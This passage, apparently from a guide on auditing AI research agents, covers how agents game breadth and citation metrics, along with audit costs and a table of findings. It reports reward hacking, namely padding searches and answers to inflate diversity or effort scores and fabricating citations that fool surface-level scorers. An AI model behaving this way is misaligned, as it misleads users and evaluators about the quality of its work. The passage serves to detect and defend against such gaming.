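If developers know that users check breadth, they may train agents to score well on it. *SE-Search* (2026) already bases part of its training reward on the number of valid, distinct queries. This reward can improve an agent's searches, but it also makes a high count of distinct queries weaker evidence of a thorough search than it would be for an agent trained without it.

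Rewarding coverage without penalizing waste can produce an agent that rarely answers. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a small model learned to use chemistry tools under a reward for making all the necessary calls, with no penalty for unnecessary ones. It made 18.3 calls per question, when about 3.2 were needed. Half of its calls were repeats, and in 97% of runs it used up its budget without answering. Adding precision to the reward cut this to about three calls per question, and the model always finished.

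Other safeguards are easier to defeat. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model rewarded for correct and varied answers to mathematics problems. It learned to give the correct answer first and then add random text to raise its diversity score. When the researchers counted diversity only for text that resembled the problem, the model added text superficially related to the problem. A research agent could similarly open twenty marginally relevant pages after settling on its answer.

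*LexiHorizon* (2026) limits the problem by capping its bonus for search effort at 30 tool calls and giving the bonus only to agents whose answers earn some credit. But an agent with a good answer can still gain by padding its search up to 30 calls.

Citation counts can be abused in a similar way. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports that open models given the usual training to follow instructions and please users invented citations far more often when asked to provide them. A scoring model that looked only at the surface features of citations scored the trained models' output above that of untrained ones 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Naboulsi does not claim that rewards for citing caused the fabrication, since following instructions could also explain it. Either way, a user who counts sources without opening them would prefer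 the worse output.

The best protection is to use measures that are hard to fake. If an agent pads its search, its page count will rise, but the number of new relevant facts per opened page will fall. Forced continuation is also harder to satisfy by padding, because opening irrelevant pages doesn't reduce the number of important facts still to be found. Keeping the audit questions and the reference pool private and replacing them from time to time also helps.

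### What an audit costs

At $2 a run, eight runs of each version cost $32. Reading 50 extra pages at three minutes each takes two and a half hours, which costs $100 at $40 an hour, so most of the cost is human time. A user can save some of that time by starting with the 22 pages that only the old version opened, which are already in the log. If they contain nothing important, there is less reason to pay for more runs and reading.

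The audit is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds its cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new version is biased, a biased report costs its reader $5 on average, and the audit detects 80% of biased versions. For a company that will order 1,000 reports, the expected saving is $400, well above the audit's $132 cost. For a homeowner ordering one report, the expected saving is 40 cents, so it makes more sense to ask the agent for the best evidence against its conclusion.

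The table gives a reading and a next step for each main finding.

| Finding | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The drop is within the usual variation | No evidence of narrowing | Stop, or add runs if the stakes are high |
| The agent surfaces fewer pages | The queries or the search tool changed | Send the logged queries of both versions to the same search engine |
| It opens fewer pages, and continuation adds almost nothing | An efficient cut | Accept it, and repeat the check after the next update |
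| Continuation adds important facts on both sides | It stopped too early, with no sign of bias | Raise the budget or change the stopping rule |
| The agent's continuation adds nothing, but outside queries do | The agent was stuck | Start new runs from different queries |
| Six of seven new facts oppose the conclusion | Possible bias, but chance could explain it | Test fresh tasks and build a reference pool |
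| 24 of 30 oppose it, well above the pool's share | One-sided evidence | Use swap tests to look for the cause |
| The evidence or conclusion follows the user's hint | The hint steers the agent | Leave guesses out of the request, or ask for contrary evidence |
| Hiding domain names changes what the agent opens | A source preference, possibly justified | Compare the reliability of the chosen and skipped pages |
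| It leaves unwelcome sites at a higher marginal yield | Possible bias, by an untested method | Check for differences in reliability and reading effort |
| It opens contrary pages, but the report omits them | A loss after reading | Check the report against the opened pages, since more searching won't help |
| Page counts rise, but useful facts do not | Padding or waste | Judge the agent by new facts per page |
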